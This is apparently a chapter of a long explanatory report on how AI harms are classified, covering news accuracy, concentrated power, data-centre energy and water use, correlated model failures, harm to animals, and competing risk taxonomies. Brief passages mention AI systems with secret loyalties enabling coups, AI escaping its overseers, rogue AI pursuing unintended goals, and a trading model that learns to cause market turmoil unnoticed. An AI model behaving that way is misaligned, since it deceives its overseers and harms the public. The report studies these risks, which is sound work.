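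Studies of everyday use have found mixed results on whether AI leaves the public better informed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The answers date from mid-2025, and broadcasters have a stake in the findings because chatbots compete with them for readers.

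In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues report that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, those who researched political questions with a chatbot gained as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet. This can be true even if chatbots give flawed answers, because the web pages people would otherwise read are often flawed too.

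Neither study measured trust, which may be the more important shared interest. People who know that any recording could be fake may start to doubt genuine ones, and a politician can then dismiss real evidence as a forgery. Fact-checking each answer doesn't detect this loss of trust.

### Concentrated power

Society has separate economic and political reasons to worry if a few companies own the systems that inform, employ and advise everyone else.

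The economic reason is ordinary market power. A company without serious rivals can charge more, pay suppliers less and stop improving its product. Training the strongest models takes so much computing power that few can afford it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 machines and finds that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares could be far off, but no plausible correction would make the distribution even.

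The National Board of Trade adds that a company can have market power without overcharging anyone. When software determines which products people see, a product's ranking matters more than a low price, and whoever controls the ranking can shut out a foreign competitor as effectively as a tariff. The agency fears that the EU will become as dependent on others for AI as it is for computer chips.

Such dependence does no economic harm until the supplier exploits it, as an earlier section noted, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to think that the political harm comes sooner. For Pettit, people are unfree when somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, a government whose courts and benefit offices would stop working without one company's model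 has already lost some of its independence. Its ministers will hesitate to regulate that company, even if the company never threatens them.

The more alarming version of the argument is that AI could help a small group seize power by force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. If AI systems did their work, the group would not need their consent. The paper's main concerns are systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. This is an argument about the future, not a finding, and it assumes that AI can replace people in jobs where refusal matters.

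AI could also harm society gradually, without anyone plotting it. Governments depend on their citizens' work and taxes, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most income came from AI, that reason would weaken. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that they tend to be less democratic, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) covered a longer period and found no such effect, so the precedent is uncertain.

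The two harms can require opposite remedies. Competition authorities can break up a dominant company or make it share its infrastructure, and either would help lower prices. A government that took over the country's AI industry could quickly end the private monopoly, but it would hold the power that Davidson and colleagues fear most.

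## Harm to ecosystems and to shared systems

Lists of AI harms use the word "ecosystem" for both the natural environment and any human-made system whose parts depend on each other, such as banking, a supply chain or a power grid. NIST's framework puts both under one heading, as the UN advisory body's first list did. The UN scientific panel also has a single chapter on "security, systems and environmental implications", which covers both software flaws and discarded hardware.

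It makes sense to group ecosystems with shared systems because damage spreads through connections in both. A factory that drains an aquifer dries out the wells of farmers it has never dealt with, and a failing bank can bring down lenders who never met its customers. It is also hard to find anyone responsible for the whole system. Nobody owns the climate or the financial system, although many people own parts of the latter.

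Grouping ecosystems with shared systems misleads people who have to respond to the harm. Officials can halt trading, lend to a struggling bank or restart a grid within days, but they can't bring back an extinct species. Protecting one kind of system can also harm the other. Shared systems are usually protected with spare capacity, which uses up materials and energy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that a data centre running on its own gas-fired power needs 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone requires. The extra equipment makes the computing more reliable but adds to the environmental burden, and listing both kinds of harm under one heading hides that trade-off.

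### From the mine to the scrapheap

AI's environmental burden begins with producing its hardware. Miners extract copper, gallium and other metals, and chip factories use a lot of electricity and very pure water to turn them into processors. Data centres pack the processors into racks. By 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Power stations also need cooling water, and those that burn coal or gas emit carbon dioxide. Operators replace the processors after a few years, and the old ones become electronic waste.

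Electricity is the best-measured part of this chain. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports world consumption of 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand.

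A United Nations University report of June 2026 gave a slightly lower figure for 2025, 448 TWh. It linked that electricity to 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Argentina emits, according to AP's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026). Both totals include data centres that stream films and store email. For AI alone, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2026), a peer-reviewed study, gives a range of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes, which is wide because technology companies disclose so little.

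Estimates of water use vary even more. The same study estimates that AI used between 313 and 765 billion litres in 2025. The Canadian radio station CJWW cites a United Nations University figure of 4.5 trillion litres, which covers all data centres but counts only the water needed to generate their electricity. That works out at about ten litres per kilowatt-hour. Such estimates depend heavily on whether researchers count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which would occur even without AI.

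The choice of what to count matters just as much for a single prompt. Google estimates that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumes 0.26 millilitres of water. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not generating the electricity. At ten litres per kilowatt-hour, that would add 2.4 millilitres, about nine times as much. Google calculates the carbon figure after crediting itself for the clean energy it buys. The result works out to 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 420 from the United Nations University's totals.

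Harms from minerals and waste are the least understood of AI's environmental harms. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* reports that AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, much of it bound for poorer countries with weak safeguards. That would be roughly 3% of the 82 million tonnes that the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024) forecasts for all electronics. The UN panel considers the politics of mineral supply understudied.

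### A billion queries a day

A query that uses 0.3 Wh is negligible for the person who makes it. The total for a billion queries a day is

0.3 Wh × 1,000,000,000 × 365 ≈ 110 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year

Both inputs need updating. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task, adjusted them to count the same parts of the system, and estimated that a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Together these figures give 310 GWh a year. A similar calculation in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives 750 megawatt-hours a day, or about 270 GWh a year. The paper also points out that people trigger AI without asking for it, for example when an app recommends something, so a count of messages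 misses part of the use.

The message count is out of date. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users then and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz's interview with one of the company's product leads. If each user still sends as many messages, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day.

A bigger problem is that 0.34 Wh describes a typical query, but calculating a total requires the average. Suppose nine people ask short questions that use 0.3 Wh each and one person sets a hard problem that uses 3.9 Wh. The typical query still uses 0.3 Wh, but the average is 0.66 Wh. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found a median of 0.31 Wh but calculated that a billion queries would need 0.7 GWh, more than twice what the median suggests. Part of the difference comes from queries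 that use more energy and part from networking and spare machines. If a tenth of the queries were long, the billion would need 1.7 GWh.

| Assumptions | Energy per query | Queries a day | Energy a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 Wh | 1 billion | 110 GWh |
| Published figures, mid-2025 messages | 0.34 Wh | 2.5 billion | 310 GWh |
| Messages scaled up to November 2026 users | 0.34 Wh | 4.3 billion | 530 GWh |
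| Average query in place of typical query | 0.7 Wh | 4.3 billion | 1,100 GWh |
| One query in ten is long | 1.7 Wh | 4.3 billion | 2,700 GWh |

The last row is 24 times the first but still only about half of one per cent of what data centres used in 2025, so chat on its own is a small load. Some of the alarming figures rest on an outdated input. Changing Times' *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI* reports that the United Nations University used a figure of up to 3 Wh for an AI-assisted search. That is about nine times the newer figures and close to a 2023 estimate that Bahi traces to early analyst assumptions.

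Agents can use far more electricity than chat. When a person asks an agent to fix a program, the agent may call the model dozens of times and reread a growing amount of text at each call. Bahi estimates that one such task uses 150 Wh, as much as 440 short answers. If a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day and asked twenty short questions, they would use 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are forecast to use in 2026. The 150 Wh figure comes from one analyst's usage logs, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even at a fifth of that figure, agents in this scenario would use far more electricity than chat.

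A single institution can also underestimate its AI electricity use if it multiplies a typical energy figure per prompt by the number of prompts typed. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students and found that this method gave an underestimate by a factor of about 3.4. A tenth of the requests took some 60% of the energy, and one prompt could set off several calls to a model. Their central estimate was 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, a tiny amount for a university. In their high-use scenario for 2030, it rises to 287 megawatt-hours, and the method would be off by a factor of 15.

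### Savings and rebound

The figures so far cover AI's direct footprint, the resources used to build and run it. How people use AI may matter more. A program that tunes a cement kiln saves fuel, while one that finds new oil deposits increases fuel use. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome barriers such as a lack of digital skills. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres might use in 2030.

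The comparison favours AI because it sets a potential saving against a forecast of actual use. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. An increase near the top of that range would cancel the saving. Either the saving or the added demand could exceed AI's direct footprint, so data centres' electricity use alone can't show whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than any growth from AI.

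Rebound is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. If a more efficient car leads its owner to drive further, part of the fuel saving disappears. Turnbull-McRae (2026), in *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*, calls the belief that better efficiency will solve AI's energy problem a trap. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which means it had been about 8 Wh. But if one prompt in twenty became an agent task using 150 Wh, average use per prompt would return to about 8 Wh.

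Strictly, growth in use counts as rebound only if efficiency caused it. People may be turning to agents mainly because agents have become good at the work, in which case total use would have risen even without the efficiency gains. Nobody has convincingly separated the two causes, and the UN panel writes only that rebound effects "may" offset the gains.

### The turbines in Memphis

A world total doesn't show who lives near the power supply. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in a disused factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't deliver enough electricity quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, had counted 35 turbines from the air, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. None had an air-pollution permit, and local officials held that temporary turbines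 didn't need one in their first year.

The data centre is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry around it. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. *Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels rose 79% in the immediate area of the data centre and 9% in Boxtown. The city tested the air over two days in June and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In July the county approved 15 turbines. The following January the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea that putting turbines on trailers exempts them from permits.

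If all 35 turbines had run at full power for a year, they would have produced 3.7 TWh, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use worldwide. The people who breathe the exhaust are identifiable, and their complaint is about asthma. Under the UN's final list, the case would count as excessive consumption of energy, although much of the harm is to individuals. Like the rejected job applicants, these people would have trouble proving what caused the harm, because a doctor can't usually tell which asthma attacks the turbines caused.

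In such disputes, it also matters whether the data centre is already running. UNRIC mentions Uruguay, where plans for a data centre that would need a lot of water coincided with a 2023 drought that left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre hadn't been built, so it couldn't have used any of the water. The residents' objection concerned who would get water in the next drought, which is a risk and not yet a harm. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are already drawing on supplies during long droughts.

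### When every firm has the same model

Shared systems can also fail when their members all make the same mistake at once. A market stays fairly calm when its members make different mistakes, because when one firm sells foolishly, others will buy. Suppose ten investment funds each have a model that wrongly recommends selling everything on 1% of trading days. If the errors are independent, three or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 35 years. If all ten rely on the same model, all ten will sell together two or three times a year. Each fund makes as many mistakes in either case, so a regulator who tested the funds one at a time would find no difference.

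In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making a fall in prices worse. A similar problem can develop more slowly in lending. If many banks rely on models with the same flaw, they may all underestimate the same risk and lend too much, as banks did with American mortgages before 2008. The committee also considered whether a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without its owners intending or noticing this.

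The committee warned about what could happen and didn't claim that AI had already caused a crisis. But British financial firms already depend on outside suppliers, which provided a third of the AI uses in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The three most commonly named model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% two years earlier.

Using different suppliers may reduce shared failures less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So a bank that switches to a better model may get one that fails when its rivals' models do.

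Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models mostly relied on their own information and copied other traders less than people do, which could mean fewer bubbles. But traders who don't copy each other will still sell together if they share a model and it misreads a piece of news. This can also happen without modern AI. In August 2007, several computer-driven hedge funds with similar strategies lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares.

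In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Protective equipment at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. Each data centre's response was sensible, but it was dangerous for all of them to respond together, because a grid that suddenly has far too much power can become unstable. Operators avoided a blackout, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, later published a review of the event. AI adds a further strain because the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

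Regulators have begun to address the fact that no one is responsible for the system as a whole. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to finance and put them under direct oversight. This oversight is better suited to supplier failure than to correlated judgement. A cloud outage is obvious within minutes, but a flaw shared by many lending models might take years to show up.

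### Can an ecosystem be a victim?

If harm is a setback to an interest, an ecosystem can be a victim only if it has interests. Financial systems and power grids clearly have none. If everyone moved to a better payments network, for example, the loss of the old one wouldn't matter in itself. When a payments network fails, the victims are people, such as the shopkeeper who can't take payments and the worker whose wages don't arrive.

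It is harder to say whether nature itself can be harmed. Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that only beings with something like wishes, aims or awareness can have interests. That includes individual animals but not plants or whole species, although people may have strong reasons to protect plants and species. On this view, polluting a river harms only the people and animals that depend on it.

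The opposing view goes back to the American ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley argued for this view with a thought experiment in which the last person on Earth, just before dying, destroys every living thing within reach. No human is worse off, yet most people feel that the act is wrong. If they are right, nature seems to matter apart from its use to us.

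Routley's example is less decisive than it looks. Much of the horror comes from the destruction of animals, which already count on Feinberg's view. If the last person destroys only moss and lichen, the intuition that the act is wrong weakens, though many people still have it. An act can also be wrong without having a victim, as vandalising a painting might be. The example could therefore show that an ecosystem has value without showing that anything can be good or bad *for* it.

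People who argue that ecosystems can be victims have the most trouble with that last step. They point out that a forest recovers after a fire, as if it were pursuing its own health. Harley Cahen replied in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988) that the recovery is a by-product of many organisms each pursuing its own survival. A market also tends to recover after a shock, and nobody concludes that it wants to. Cahen's reply seems right. It also explains why it is so tempting to put ecosystems and shared systems under one heading, since both can look like a single creature looking after itself.

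The law can treat nature as a victim without settling the philosophical question. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with guardians to speak for it. Companies are legal persons too, and few people think that a company can suffer. Like the Aarhus Convention, legal standing for a river lets somebody go to court without waiting for an injured human to come forward. It also changes the remedy, because a court that treats the river as the injured party would order the polluter to clean it up, while a court that sees it only as a route by which pollution reaches people might order the polluter to pay each resident for bottled water. That is a good practical reason to keep the environment as a separate level, even for someone who thinks Feinberg was right, but it doesn't support putting finance in that level as well.

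### Animals

Sorting harms by level tends to leave out animals. They can suffer, so they are victims in the same sense as people, but a list of harmed individuals usually includes only humans, and a list of environmental harms covers resources and emissions.

In October 2025 a Waymo driverless car ran over and killed KitKat, a San Francisco corner-shop cat who was popular in the neighbourhood. The law treats a pet as its owner's property, so an incident report would record a small loss to the shopkeeper but not the harm to the cat itself.

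Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, offer a framework that would include it. They adapted a scheme by the animal-welfare scientist David Fraser and sort harms by how human activity brings them about:

- intentional harm that society condemns, such as using AI to help poachers find rare animals
- intentional harm that society accepts, such as using AI to run intensive farms
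- direct unintended harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cat
- indirect unintended harm, such as damage to habitats from AI's use of energy and materials
- forgone benefits, where people could have used AI to help animals and did not

Farming probably matters most, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. A camera that detects lameness early may spare a cow weeks of pain. The same technology may let one worker oversee many more animals, which makes larger and more crowded farms profitable. Whether AI harms farm animals therefore depends on the comparison, because each cow may be better off than she would have been on the same farm without the camera, while more cows may live on such farms. The framework's last category has the same difficulty as the UN's entry on underuse of AI. The framework also mixes two ways of sorting harms, since it covers only harms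 to animals but divides them by pathway.

Official texts mostly leave animals out. Neither of the UN advisory body's boxes lists them, and the UN panel's environmental findings cover energy, water, emissions, minerals and waste. NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as possible victims, but not animals. The EU's AI Act includes environmental protection among its aims but not animal welfare. Its definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property or the environment, so a faulty feeding system that starved a barn of pigs could count because the farmer had lost valuable property.

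The exception is the EU's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, published in July 2025. It includes risks to "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks for them to consider. The phrase creates no duty to measure anything, and a company could satisfy it by writing a single sentence about it. But it does list harm to animals separately from damage to a farmer's property or to the environment.

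## Sorting risks by how the harm comes about

Sorting risks by pathway means grouping harms that similar changes would prevent. A driverless car that runs over a cat and a camera system that lets a farmer crowd more cows into a barn both harm animals, but they belong in different groups. The car needs better sensors or more cautious software. The cameras already work as intended, so preventing the harm would require changing the economics of dairy farming or the law on how many cows a barn may hold.

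### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who wrote about AI risk usually divided it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses a system unethically, most clearly when they want to do harm. In an accident, the system does something nobody intended, such as misreading the road and crashing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both ideas concentrate on the last step before the harm and so lead to remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for criminals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back as well, at structure, their term for the incentives and competitive pressures that people face.

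Their historical example is the railway. In 1914 European armies travelled by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise fast and fully or not at all. On one reading of the period, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody acted out of malice. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, a country that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it wanted no war. The fighting itself might not involve any AI.

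In such situations, changing one person's behaviour may achieve very little. Suppose ten companies are about to release new models, and each release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If one company delays its release for six months of testing and cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls only to

1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.99 ≈ 62%

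If all ten do the same, it falls to about 10%. But each company has a reason not to go first, because its rivals would gain six months of sales. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to shared rules and institutions. They cite as one precedent the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals.

Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite later findings that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.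 More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, and it works less well as a third category. Incentives contribute to most accidents and many crimes, so a category for every harm with a structural cause would include nearly everything. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, allows for a category of harms in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the category's boundaries would be vague.

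### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Governments initiated the report at a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, published in February 2026.

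| Category | Risks it covers | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Faked content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the security flaws that the organisers had planted in real software |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions |
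| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; effects on human autonomy | Four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one online job platform were earning 5.2% less a month |

The report covers evidence up to December 2025, and its statements about what AI can't do have quickly become outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks on their own, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later section examines this incident.

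The first two categories are pathways. So is the third, systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act gives the term a different meaning.) But the two risks they put in this category are named after what is harmed, the labour market and human autonomy, and some of the harms under "autonomy" don't require widespread deployment. In one study they cite, clinicians' rate of finding tumours without AI had dropped by about six percentage points after three months of working with an AI assistant. That could happen in a single hospital even if nobody else used AI.

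The scheme therefore mixes two rules, and some of its contents could easily go in other categories. The chapter on manipulation comes under malicious use, but it also covers companion apps that foster dependence because their makers designed them to hold users' attention, perhaps out of greed but hardly out of malice. Loss of control counts as a malfunction if an AI system escapes its overseers, but Bengio and colleagues treat it partly as a matter of autonomy if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

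The mixture is understandable. When a harm comes from millions of ordinary uses of AI, the cause is just widespread use, which gives an author little basis for dividing up a chapter. The obvious next step is to divide it by who or what is harmed. Bengio and colleagues also say that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and offer them as a way to analyse mechanisms of harm.

The three categories do not cover all the harms AI can cause. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities and leaves those subjects to others, including the UN scientific panel. A scheme that sorts risks by how the harm comes about could also have included hiring software that marks down women and data centres that drain reservoirs, but these fall outside the scope chosen for the 2026 edition.

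### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, the MIT catalogue from the first section, combines other people's lists of AI risks. For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and found 17,288 unique records. They screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the likely candidates first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts recommended another 122 between May 2024 and December 2025, and 31 of those qualified, bringing the total to 74. The team then copied out all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk.

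This method gives a good picture of what people who write frameworks worry about, but it leaves out documents in languages other than English and frameworks for a single sector, such as medicine. Only 25 of the 74 documents are peer-reviewed articles, which is normal for a young field.

To categorize all these risks, the researchers started from an existing scheme, tried to sort the risks into it, changed it wherever risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. This didn't produce a single taxonomy. In an earlier version of the paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain that some frameworks list broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others list narrower hazards or harms, such as "Noisy Training Data", and that neither kind of entry could be a subdivision of the other. So they built two taxonomies and gave each risk a place in both where they could.

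The Causal Taxonomy has three separate questions, and every risk gets exactly one answer to each question. The shares cover the 1,480 risks described in enough detail to classify.

| Question | Most common answers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the harm? | AI system 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | about 30% |
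| Timing: when does the risk arise? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13% | 25% |

The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and a risk can belong to more than one. The April 2025 breakdown covers 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks.

| Domain | Share of risks | Share of frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 76% |
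| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |

No framework covers all 24 subdomains, and the average framework covers eight. In the current version, only 7% of frameworks mention risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

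Keeping two taxonomies is better than combining causes and effects in one list, but the separation isn't complete. The Domain Taxonomy includes some causes, although Slattery and colleagues describe it as a classification by effects. "Malicious actors and misuse" is a cause, and so are two subdomains of the socioeconomic domain, competition between developers and failures of governance. A woman who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice suffers an economic harm, but her case falls under fraud, in the domain for malicious actors.

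The definition of intent is also unusual, because a risk counts as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. In everyday speech, a company that automates its call centre intends to save money and expects to lay people off. Under the Repository's wording, the layoffs could be intentional too. That may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the 35% probably includes risks that involve no malice.

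### What frameworks list and what people report

The Repository's percentages are based on counts of entries in documents, so a worry that twenty authors repeat counts for more than one that a single author spotted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that applies the same categories to 1,600 actual incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms. Its results look rather different from the Repository's.

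According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents are intentional, compared with 35% of the catalogued risks, and 2% arose before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks. The largest domain is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents are in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which held just 5% of the catalogued risks. The initiative also found that the share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI systems.

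One explanation is that framework authors have spent too little time on ordinary crime. Tools for making fake video, voices and images have improved greatly since 2022 and now account for around half of reported incidents. The other explanation is that incident records favour harms that somebody noticed, and a flaw introduced during training may never lead to an incident that anyone can describe. Reporting to the database is voluntary, so both explanations are probably right, but the data can't show how much each contributes.

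A language model assigns these labels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences. All eight language models in the test matched the agreed causal labels more often than the two experts had matched each other. That sounds impressive, but the test didn't correct for luck on these labels. If 98% of incidents arise after deployment, two coders who guessed in those proportions would agree on timing

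0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 96%

of the time without reading a word. The studies in the first section, which corrected for chance, found that coders agreed less about causes than about the type of harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet formally tested whether outsiders can apply their categories reliably.

### Races, rogue systems and indifference

Other researchers have sorted only the worst outcomes by cause. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe and match each to a kind of cause:

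- Malicious use is the intentional cause, as when terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- AI races are the environmental or structural cause. Armies or companies in competition give AI systems more and more decisions to make, until people have lost control of their own affairs.
- Organisational risks are the accidental cause, when a laboratory with poor safety practices has a disaster.
- Rogue AIs are the internal cause. A system may chase a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted, or its goals may drift over time.

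The main difference from Zwetsloot and Dafoe is that accidents are now split into two categories. The split is justified because the two kinds of accident need very different remedies. A laboratory that lets a dangerous model leak needs better security and procedures, but a model that pursues the wrong goal could do damage even in a well-run laboratory, so preventing that harm requires different research.

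*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-scale harms by whose actions led to them and whether anyone in particular is accountable. If so many people contributed that nobody in particular is accountable, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". If particular creators are accountable, the type depends on what they expected. The harm was "bigger than expected" if they did not expect their system to have a large effect on society, and "worse than expected" if they expected a large effect but a good one. If they knew that it would do damage and went ahead for profit or influence, the type is "wilful indifference". The remaining two types are deliberate attacks, one by criminals and the other by states.

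In theory, the flowchart has no gaps or overlaps, because each answer leads to exactly one branch. But classifying a harm in practice depends heavily on what the creators expected, which they have an incentive to misreport. The scheme also isn't meant to rank harms, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the scheme doesn't explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of everyone.

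The table shows roughly how the four schemes line up.

| What went wrong | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wanted to do harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Criminal or state attack |
| A system failed | Accident | Malfunctions | Organisational risks | Bigger or worse than expected |
| A system pursued goals its makers didn't want | Accident | Malfunctions | Rogue AIs | Bigger or worse than expected |
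| Many people's reasonable choices added up to harm | Structure | Systemic risks | AI races | Diffusion of responsibility |
| A company foresaw the damage and went ahead | Misuse, read broadly | No clear place | Partly AI races | Wilful indifference |

The frameworks agree closely on the first row and poorly on the last. Newer ones follow a similar pattern. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for instance, use misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Yet it is not rare for a company to knowingly accept damage. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines beside a neighbourhood in Memphis, and any company that does this can look up what the turbines emit. Critch and Russell usefully give such cases their own heading, though outsiders will often struggle to tell indifference from an honest belief that the effects would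 be small.

### Finding the people who can act

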